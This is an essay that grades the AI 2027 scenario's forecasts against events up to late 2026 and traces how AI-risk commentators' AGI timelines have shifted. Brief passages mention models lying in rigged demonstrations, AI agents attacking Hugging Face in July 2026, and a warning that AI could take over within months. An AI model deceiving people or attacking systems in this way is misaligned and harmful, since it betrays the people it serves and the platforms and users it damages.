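AI 2027 gave OpenBrain, its fictional leading AI company, a long lead, but AI Futures Project's grading of the scenario put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader asked how the lead could be scored without naming the leader, when different companies were ahead at different things. The reader had also expected OpenBrain to keep its best model to itself for months, whereas the public now seemed to be getting new coding agents after about one month. AI Futures Project agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this.

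The mid-2026 passage on China was "more of a miss". In the scenario, China sends all the chips it makes or smuggles to a site with about 10% of the world's AI computing power. The authors are not experts on China, but they thought they would have heard if the government had merged the country's AI projects. In March, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) gave full nationalisation a 9% chance. The passage did better on other details. It put Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the authors estimated in August that the real gap was about seven months.

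At 75% of the scenario's pace, its mid-2026 arrives at about the beginning of December 2026. A slower pace can excuse almost any missed date for a while. To their credit, the authors did not use this excuse in August to say that China was merely late. It would have been weak anyway, because a government doesn't reorganise an industry on a schedule set by benchmark scores.

Revenue grew faster than *AI 2027* predicted. The scenario had the leading company earning $18 billion a year at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The prediction for 2026 was $55 billion, and press reports put both OpenAI and Anthropic above that by September. Valuations have grown more slowly than predicted. Lifland says the scenario has the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026 and $3 trillion in December. If that valuation grew at a steady rate, it would have been close to $2 trillion in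 September, when OpenAI was seeking investment at about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

AI 2027's biggest error, by its authors' own account, was its forecast of public attention to AI. The survey they used showed no increase, but they wonder whether they chose the wrong measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They could be right. Someone asked to name the most important problem facing the country, for example, could worry about AI every week and still answer "inflation". But people who work on AI spend their days with others who talk about it, so their impression isn't good evidence either.

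Including public attention in the average is also questionable. It is a fair test of the story, but a lack of public attention doesn't make AI improve more slowly. Excluding attention would raise the pace and make the predicted dates earlier.

### Has the mainstream stopped waiting for the hype to pass?

In the AI 2027 scenario, mainstream opinion moves by late 2026 from "maybe the hype will blow over" to "guess this is the next big thing". Traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, gave this prediction a 67% chance in October 2025 and 62% the following March, but only 61 people were trading on the whole set of predictions. The market closes on 31 December.

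The market's creator set rules for some of the other predictions but not for this one. Those rules can matter more than the scenario's wording. For example, in the scenario, AI can do everything taught in a computer science degree, and in March traders gave this a 48% chance. The creator will count the prediction as correct only if there is a consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer, but an AI could pass every exam in the degree and still be unable to replace one.

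AI 2027's prediction about mainstream opinion has probably come true, at least for governments, large companies and the press. AI Futures Project writes in its summary of the scenario that many academics, journalists and policymakers are still sceptical in 2025. By February 2026 Freddie deBoer was complaining that almost everyone in the media had accepted wild predictions, and in September the American president signed an accord with the AI companies. Many people still expect a crash, but that is different from expecting AI to go away, because investors can lose a fortune on a technology that changes the world, as they did with the internet in 2000.

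The general public is harder to judge, since some people dismissed even the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt.

Sceptics don't have to concede much if the prediction is right. The smartphone was also the next big thing, and Narayanan and Kapoor have compared AI to electricity from the start. They could accept the scenario's account of late 2026 and still reject all its predictions for 2027.

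### Can the authors mark their own work?

The authors publicly argue that AI is advancing dangerously fast, so a high pace supports their case. They also choose the measures, estimate those that nobody can observe, and decide how to average them. But in February they rejected an averaging method that would have put the pace at 75% or more, and they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results so that others could disagree.

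Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. The most important part of the forecast is how much AI speeds up its own development, and the forecasters had put the pace there at only 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mostly from a mistake about the starting point. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose they thought that AI was already speeding up research by a factor of 1.30 in April 2025 and predicted 1.60 by the end of the year. They later decide that the true figure in April was 1.05 and that it has since risen to 1.35. The gain is 0.30, exactly as they predicted. But if they measure from their original starting point, the pace is

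(1.35 − 1.30) ÷ (1.60 − 1.30) = 17%

This is a good answer to the claim that AI's contribution grew at a sixth of the expected rate, but it doesn't remove the error, because a company that starts further behind has more progress to make. Lifland also admits that the speed-up can't be observed directly, so the most important figure in the grading is an educated guess.

Between February and August the authors also changed what they counted. They removed the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and they left out the computing power of China's leading company because they had too little data. Dropping a single bad result can raise an average a lot, even if nothing in the world has changed. If five categories score 100%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 19%, the average is 66%, but without the 19% it is 78%.

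There were decent reasons for the changes. A mid-2025 score is a poor guide to where AI was a year later, and a commenter on the February grading pointed out that OpenAI no longer trusts SWE-bench Verified, because some of its tests are flawed and models had seen some of the solutions in training. The dropped computing predictions had mostly been on schedule, so removing them may have lowered the figure. But the rise from 65% to 70–90% reflects both real progress and a change of measures, and only a regrading with a fixed list could separate the two.

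Some of AI 2027's claims are almost impossible to grade. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can score a statement that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. In the scenario's passage on late 2025, models tell serious lies only in rigged demonstrations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did far worse outside any such setup, so the scenario may have understated the danger.

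### Does the first half test the second?

A commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories. In the first, AI improves fairly normally until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work. The commenter argued that the first could be accurate without making the second more likely, because jobs are full of tedious work that AI shows no sign of handling.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away, because they don't think the benchmarks measure progress towards it. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that Barnett and Besiroglu helped to found. A high score would lead Lifland, but not Mechanize, to think that the second half of the scenario was closer.

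Lifland answers that there will be plenty of evidence before strong AGI, but that people will have to look for it carefully and run experiments to get more. He worries that they won't change their minds in practice, since there may be no "obvious smoking guns". He is right that the first half of AI 2027 is relevant to the second, which would look much less likely if AI had failed to take over any coding by now. But sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to keep getting better at coding, so its success there does little to distinguish the two views.

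Kokotajlo's method of stretching the dates assumes that the plot stays the same. But when a reader of *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* suggested rewriting the plot for 2030, a member of the scenario's team said that a later version "wouldn't be just the original plot then stretched out". If so, the formula gives only a rough estimate of when an Automated Coder might arrive, and is less reliable for predicting what happens next.

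In November, METR's study of Anthropic tested something much closer to the disputed part. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from it that overall AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which they calculate is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is higher, at 1.9, but it applies only to software research. If software accounts for half of AI progress and extra computing power for the other half, making software research 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, software research would need to go 2.4 times as fast.

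But five months ahead of November 2026 is April 2027, when the scenario's AI has already automated coding. METR's interviewees at Anthropic still described AI mainly as an assistant. Either the estimate of 1.7 is too high, or AI can speed up research this much without replacing the programmers. In the second case, AI 2027 would have been right about the speed but wrong about how it comes about.

Ramez Naam thinks reality is falling further behind the AI 2027 scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI can complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than in the scenario. He blames this gap on benchmarks, which favour neat tasks that a computer can mark.

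METR's tests can't settle this. AI 2027's original model predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete tasks of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, 80% of the time. On the simple curve used earlier to explain METR's method, that would mean a 50% time horizon of 480 hours, but METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours.

The AI 2027 team now expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance not far below 50% and worries that some people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

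The authors' formula makes the later claims easier to test. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the year between automated coding and superintelligence becomes 16 months and ends around December 2028. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by then, progress towards it will have been less than 47% as fast as in the scenario, and the authors will find it hard to keep saying that events are roughly on track. If the coder arrives in 2027 but superintelligence doesn't follow by 2029, they will have been right about programming, but sceptics will have a much better case that automating it doesn't set off an intelligence explosion.

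## How AI-risk commentators' timelines moved, 2018–2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had been revising their dates for AGI for years before they wrote *AI 2027*, and they have kept revising them since. In January 2026 they published their past medians, going back to 2018, in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. People who distrust AI-risk commentators, the researchers and writers who argue publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, often complain that the date is always a few years away and never arrives. The published medians make that complaint unusually easy to check.

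By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat the leading human experts at almost any kind of mental work. Here is Kokotajlo's series:

| Forecast made | Median for AGI | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None on record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None on record |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None on record |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None stated, but he had recently joined OpenAI |
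| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Events were running behind *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Published soon after the team's new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Coding agents improved faster than he expected |
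| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Three methods gave similar answers |

Lifland's series starts in 2021:

| Forecast made | Median for AGI | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to Karnofsky's forecast, and he assumed that people in AI lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
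| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | An early model gave sooner dates than he expected, and AI did well on a test of research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished *AI 2027* model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
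| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Coding agents improved faster than he expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Better modelling and more evidence |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says both men moved their timelines by "about 1.5 years". The April dates come from subtracting that amount.

Kokotajlo's biggest change, bringing his median forward by 20 years during 2020, is also the least explained. He may have been responding to GPT-3, the first language model to impress a lot of researchers, which OpenAI released in the middle of that year. Lifland says he can't remember exactly why he changed his forecast in January 2024 or in the middle of that year, so some of the reasons in these tables are guesses made years later.

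In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder, the AI a company would give up its human programmers to keep, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he also decided that an Automated Coder needed a time horizon of only one year at 80% reliability, not three. Going from three years to one removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so a large part of the change came from lowering the requirement rather than from seeing AI improve faster.

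### Why the dates are hard to compare

The two earliest numbers in Kokotajlo's series aren't really medians. In 2018 he told Metaculus that there was a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the team later said this "maybe" meant a median of 2070. Assuming a constant annual chance of AGI until it arrives, a 30% chance over 22 years would put the median around 2061. The 2070 figure could easily be off by a decade, though this matters little.

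The milestone being forecast also kept changing, and the different milestones could arrive years apart. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out, would come by 2030. In November 2023 his median for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. *AI 2027* used a superhuman coder as its milestone, the next model used the Automated Coder, and the newest forecasts mostly concern a Superhuman AI Researcher.

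In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. He had moved his dates later, but the reports misstated by how much. The Washington Post compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with his new median. The Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared 2027 with a single run of the new model, which they presented as Kokotajlo's opinion although it used Lifland's more cautious settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year.

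A single model run is a poor substitute for a person's median forecast, even when it uses that person's settings. Suppose AGI requires two steps, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, three or ten years. A run that uses the middle value for each step takes six years. But the nine possible totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 11, 11, 13, 13 and 20, and their median is 11.

A forecaster's most likely year can also mislead, because it may differ from their median. Alexander, for example, describes AGI in 2031 as his most likely scenario, but his median is 2034. The median is later because his probabilities are spread over a long period after 2031. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. A journalist could accurately quote 2031 in one article and 2034 in the next, and report a three-year "delay" when his forecast hadn't changed.

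In August 2026, AI Futures Project began giving dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the team had never settled whether to allow for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some members did while others didn't. Someone who puts AGI by mid-2029 at 50% on the new assumption, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, would put the actual chance of AGI by then at 35%. The new assumption may therefore partly explain why August's dates were slightly earlier.

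### The first model and its critic

The model behind *AI 2027* was built to predict when AI could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. A computational physicist read the model's code and published a long critique in June 2025. The most serious objection was to how one version extrapolated METR's time horizons.

That version began with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. In roughly two fifths of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of such doublings is

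4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The formula's horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, and the formula produces nonsense for any later date. This happens at the same time however short the first horizon is. To demonstrate this, a Reddit user ran the code with a first horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for superhuman coding was still in 2026.

The formula also hid a big disagreement between the forecasters. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about 1.5 working months, while Lifland thought it needed ten years. Reaching Lifland's threshold would take about 28 months longer if every doubling took the same time, but only eight months longer if each doubling was shorter than the last. The two men seemed to agree on the date largely because of a curve that the critic thought they had barely justified. They also hadn't allowed for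 any uncertainty in the 10%, though it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

The critic accepted that the model only needed the curve to hold up to the threshold, not for ever, but wanted evidence for such an unusual shape and found the arguments for it weak. For example, the authors had cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. The critic showed that this would make progress look faster than it was, so if anything it weakened their case.

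Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He disagreed with much of what it said about method, but he agreed to remove the argument about release delays, and his updated model gave a range for the 10%. Corrections to the model were one reason he moved his own median from 2031 to 2033 the next month. He had never fully trusted the model, which put the superhuman coder at the end of 2028. His own estimate was 2030, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet, and in August 2026 he said he was glad he had made that allowance.

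In December 2025 the team replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which tracks "effective compute", a combination of the computing power used for training and improvements in software. In the model, the Automated Coder arrives at a set level of effective compute, and AI speeds up the research that leads there. The team runs the simulation many times with values from each author's own ranges. At first the team used METR's horizons to set the level. By August 2026 it was listing two "huge weaknesses" of that method: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and people disagree strongly about whether the doublings speed up, an objection the critic had made 14 months earlier.

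### From 2x to 20x

The team's favourite alternative uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1x means no change in speed, so the gain is the uplift minus one. A simple version of the model assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals until AI can code without the programmers.

Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2x in August 2026, the uplift for an Automated Coder at 20x, and the doubling time at five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

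log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 = 21 months

That gives May 2028. He thought the present uplift could be as low as 1.04x, the bottom of METR's range for its second trial. The gain would then have to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or about 44 months.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | May 2028 |
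| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 20x | 10 months | February 2030 |

The full model's median for the uplift needed is 32x, which delays the date by less than four months. Even a starting gain 25 times smaller delays it by less than two years. Sceptics would therefore challenge the forecast more effectively by disputing the doubling time than by arguing that AI barely helps programmers today.

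The evidence for it is thin and comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, the gain above 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo raised his estimate to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

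This calculation still works if staff exaggerate the gain, provided they always do so by the same proportion. But the first survey's figure was the median answer among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second's was a geometric mean of a different group's answers. Changing the group or the type of average can produce part of a doubling, and there were fewer than four doublings in total.

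The third method uses revenue. AI companies' revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the authors guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it builds an Automated Coder, then estimate when it will reach that revenue. They expect growth to slow from Anthropic's earlier tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

All three methods gave much the same date, and Kokotajlo said this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement should reassure us only a little, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and concede that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards answers they already believed. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own inputs. Brendan Halstead, the third author, was more cautious and lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030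 to 60%.

### What changed in November 2026

Three months later the team found that its forecasts had been much too slow. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. Lifland's median had been around 2030, so his estimate moved about three years earlier. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AGI, as it defines the term, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development very much.

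The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. The team infers a 1.7x speed-up from the report, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that by November. The team tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) gives July or September 2027. Using Anthropic's index of how much research AI does gives late 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives the latest date, mid-2028.

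They also discarded every simulation that didn't reach a 1.7x speed-up by November, and the median date among the remaining runs was February 2027. This filtering is reasonable if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. But if the model is wrong, those runs may have reached 1.7x for reasons unrelated to the real world, and their predictions for next year are worth very little. The researchers looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. The dates got later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2x in May, so the answer depends on another number that nobody has measured well.

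METR's range was wide. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast, and most of the case for 2027 would disappear. The authors said they had hurried and asked for corrections.

Naam thinks they are looking at the wrong evidence. Using the companies' own data, he calculates that AI can complete real research tasks with 80% reliability only if they are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmarks suggest a figure 33 times longer for OpenAI. If task length doubles every four months, a gap that size would mean a delay of only 20 months, but he finds that the gap is growing. His figures depend on which jobs researchers choose to hand over, and he had to adjust OpenAI's number upwards for unclear or impossible requests. Still, his figures measure the work that is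 supposed to accelerate, unlike most of the evidence on either side.

Zvi complains that people are now correcting mistakes they should have noticed months ago from the companies' statements. His complaint is partly fair. An outside investigation is better evidence than a company's own announcements, but the team was already using Anthropic's staff surveys in August.

### Other people who moved

Paul Christiano is a leading alignment researcher who works for the American government. In March 2026, writing in a personal capacity, he said that the world was around the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2021, and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. He also said that there were no longer any strong numerical signs that transformative AI wasn't close, and that people were "flying blind". By November, according to Zvi, Christiano was warning that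 AI could take over within six to twelve months and calling for a pause.

In October, Jack Clark of Anthropic brought his forecast for full recursive self-improvement forward by a year. He now thinks it is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). Part of his reason was a new test of research taste, in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts on eight tasks, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The test covers designing experiments and reading their results, but not choosing which problem to work on. Recent results in mathematics also helped to change Clark's mind, after he had said at the start of the year that AI hadn't yet shown much creativity.

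Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and co-founder of OpenAI, changed his mind faster than any of them. In October 2025 he called AI agents slop and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he compared them to a "powerful alien tool" and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin cites him as an example of how quickly the mood changed. But Karpathy was reacting to coding agents, and someone can be astonished by those without changing when they expect AGI.

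Wiblin's timelines shortened by about a year over the first half of 2026. In January he thought fully automated AI research was plausible by 2029 or 2030 and would have been shocked to see it in 2027. In July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. Useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he'd guessed, and revenue had grown very quickly. He had also been wrong to think that AI needed ever more computing power to answer each question and might soon cost more than a person. A Redwood Research analysis found that when AI succeeded at METR's tasks, it still cost about 3% of what a person would charge.

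He still sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows which skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. It might need the insight of the very best researchers, or it might manage with mediocre judgement and a great many copies. Current training may be unable to produce some of those skills, such as learning from very few examples. It is also unclear how much training on code, where a computer can check the answer, improves work that no computer can check. And if experiments depend mainly on chips, Anthropic could replace its whole staff with AI and only double the speed of its research. Wiblin adds that by 2030 the industry will be using so much of the world's chip production that it won't be able to expand its training as quickly as before.

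The philosopher Toby Ord argues for treating many dates as possible in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away.

These commentators read and talk to each other, so their forecasts are not independent. Kokotajlo changed his timeline in February 2025 because of Lifland's argument, and again in August after speaking to Greenblatt. Lifland changed his in 2024 partly because of the people he was spending time with. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and leans towards Lifland. He also says he hasn't changed his mind since *AI 2027*, because his dates were always later than the group's. When five people change their timelines after reading the same METR report, their changes count as one piece of evidence.

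### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra chose ten tasks that AI might do by the end of the year, and gave five of them about an 80% chance each and the other five about 20%. She scored these forecasts in mid-August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from the models Fable and Sol. The other commentators mostly haven't made and scored such specific forecasts.

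| | Chance of 80% | By August | Chance of 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt | Close | A ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
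| Designing games | Two hours of visual novel, as good as the trashiest on sale | Probably done | A ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

The clearest success was at the Olympiad, where several AI systems got full marks. A year earlier they had all failed the hardest problem. Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, while an earlier model had spent months on a different one. The journal paper was harder to judge. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs that a computer could check, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write them up. She decided that AI had beaten her forecast "in spirit". AI had probably not planned a wedding yet, because Cotra would have heard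 about the first one.

Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted. Her probabilities add up to five completed tasks by the end of the year, and about 61% of the forecast period had passed by mid-August, so a steady pace would have produced roughly three by then. AI had clearly completed two, which is behind that pace. Including two doubtful successes, a visual novel and an unwritten paper, brings the total to four, which is about 30% ahead. Her conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on counting the doubtful successes.

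She doesn't apply the same speed-up to her forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because she chose these tasks partly for being easy to specify, which tends to make them easy for AI. Results also varied by subject, with mathematics well ahead of schedule and organising things and making films roughly on track. A sceptic who thinks AI is improving quickly where a computer can mark the answers, and slowly elsewhere, would have predicted something like this.

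### What larger groups expect

Surveys and forecasting sites mostly give later dates. The table puts some of them next to the individual forecasts.

| Who | What has to arrive | Median | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 | April 2026 |
| Lifland | The same | About mid-2033 | April 2026 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | June 2026 |
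| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test, a reading test, a school maths exam and an old video game | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system that passes a harder Turing test, knows many subjects, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help | 2047 | Late 2023 |
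| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |

The researchers' date of 2047 comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts. A year earlier, the same question had given 2060. AI Impacts also asked some researchers a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. A 69-year difference from a change of wording suggests that many of them had no settled view.

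In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median arrival year was 2050. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, gave 2047 on the same assumption.

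The Institute's definition is no harder to satisfy than Kokotajlo's, and is arguably a little easier, because outperforming nine in ten lawyers is easier than matching the top ones. The twenty years between their timelines are therefore a real disagreement about speed. However, the Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

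In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI around 2027. By July 2026 their date had slipped to August 2028, whereas Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wiblin all shortened their timelines over the first half of 2026.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Metaculus forecasters became more pessimistic about AI. The question dates from 2020, and a single system has to pass all four tests under rules that limit what it may have seen in training. One test is a Turing test in the style of the Loebner Prize, a competition that has since closed. Companies have little reason to test their best models on a 1980s Atari game under those rules. The predicted date therefore depends partly on when somebody runs the tests, and it moves later every month that nobody does.

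### Does the date always recede?

The complaint has a long history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Recent forecasts also give the complaint some support. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 in nine months. Anyone who followed these forecasts from the release of *AI 2027* until January 2026 saw only delays.

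The complaint is wrong for the period as a whole. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was within months of the one he gave in November 2020, so his median wait for AGI shrank by almost five years, about as much time as had passed. Of the eleven changes in his record, including November's, seven moved the date earlier and four moved it later. Lifland's date has moved decades earlier since 2021. None of the medians in either man's table has passed yet, so AGI has not missed any of them.

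An honest forecaster's median date should also recede somewhat as time passes without AGI. If 2027 ends without AGI, Alexander has to discard the 25% probability he gave to its arriving by then. The remaining 75% divides in half at around 2039. His median would move from 2034 to 2039 just because time had passed, so a sceptic would be wrong to mock him for the five-year delay. In practice, he would also have learned whether AI was improving quickly or slowly, which could make the date earlier again.

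A better criticism of Kokotajlo's record is that his changes came in runs: four sooner, then four later, then three sooner. Someone who takes full account of each piece of news shouldn't be able to guess which way the next piece will push them. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, eleven changes would include two or fewer reversals about 5% of the time. This isn't strong evidence, because some of his changes are one change of mind that he mentioned twice. But it fits Zvi's complaint that these forecasters react to news too slowly, and it applies equally to his move to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026.

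Critics who say the predicted date of AGI always recedes would need to track the probability a forecaster gives to AGI by a fixed year, such as 2030. An honest forecaster's probability should rise after good news for AI and fall after bad news. If it fell at every update regardless of the news, the forecaster would be protecting a belief. Median dates that passed without AGI would also be evidence. AGI should arrive after a calibrated forecaster's median date half the time, so one miss means little. Such a forecaster would have a one-in-sixteen chance of missing four times in a row, if each median was set only after the previous one had passed. Repeating the same year doesn't add to the count, so if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's several forecasts of 2027 between 2022 and January 2025 count as one miss.

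Wider ranges also deserve some suspicion. When a reader asked how a year of new data should affect the team's uncertainty, AI Futures Project replied that it should usually shrink, but might grow if AGI came to look further away, because the probability would be spread over more years. This is mathematically sound, but it also means that forecasters become harder to prove wrong each time they push their dates back.

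The November forecasts will test the authors much more severely than the earlier ones did, because they all committed to the same year at the same time. If 2028 begins without a Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo will have missed with 2027 twice, first as his median year for AGI and then as his year for the automated researcher. The authors' one legitimate excuse would be a substantial deliberate slowdown, which they assumed would not happen. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and governments may yet do more. The authors haven't said how long a pause would have to be to count, and they should do so before the forecasts come due.
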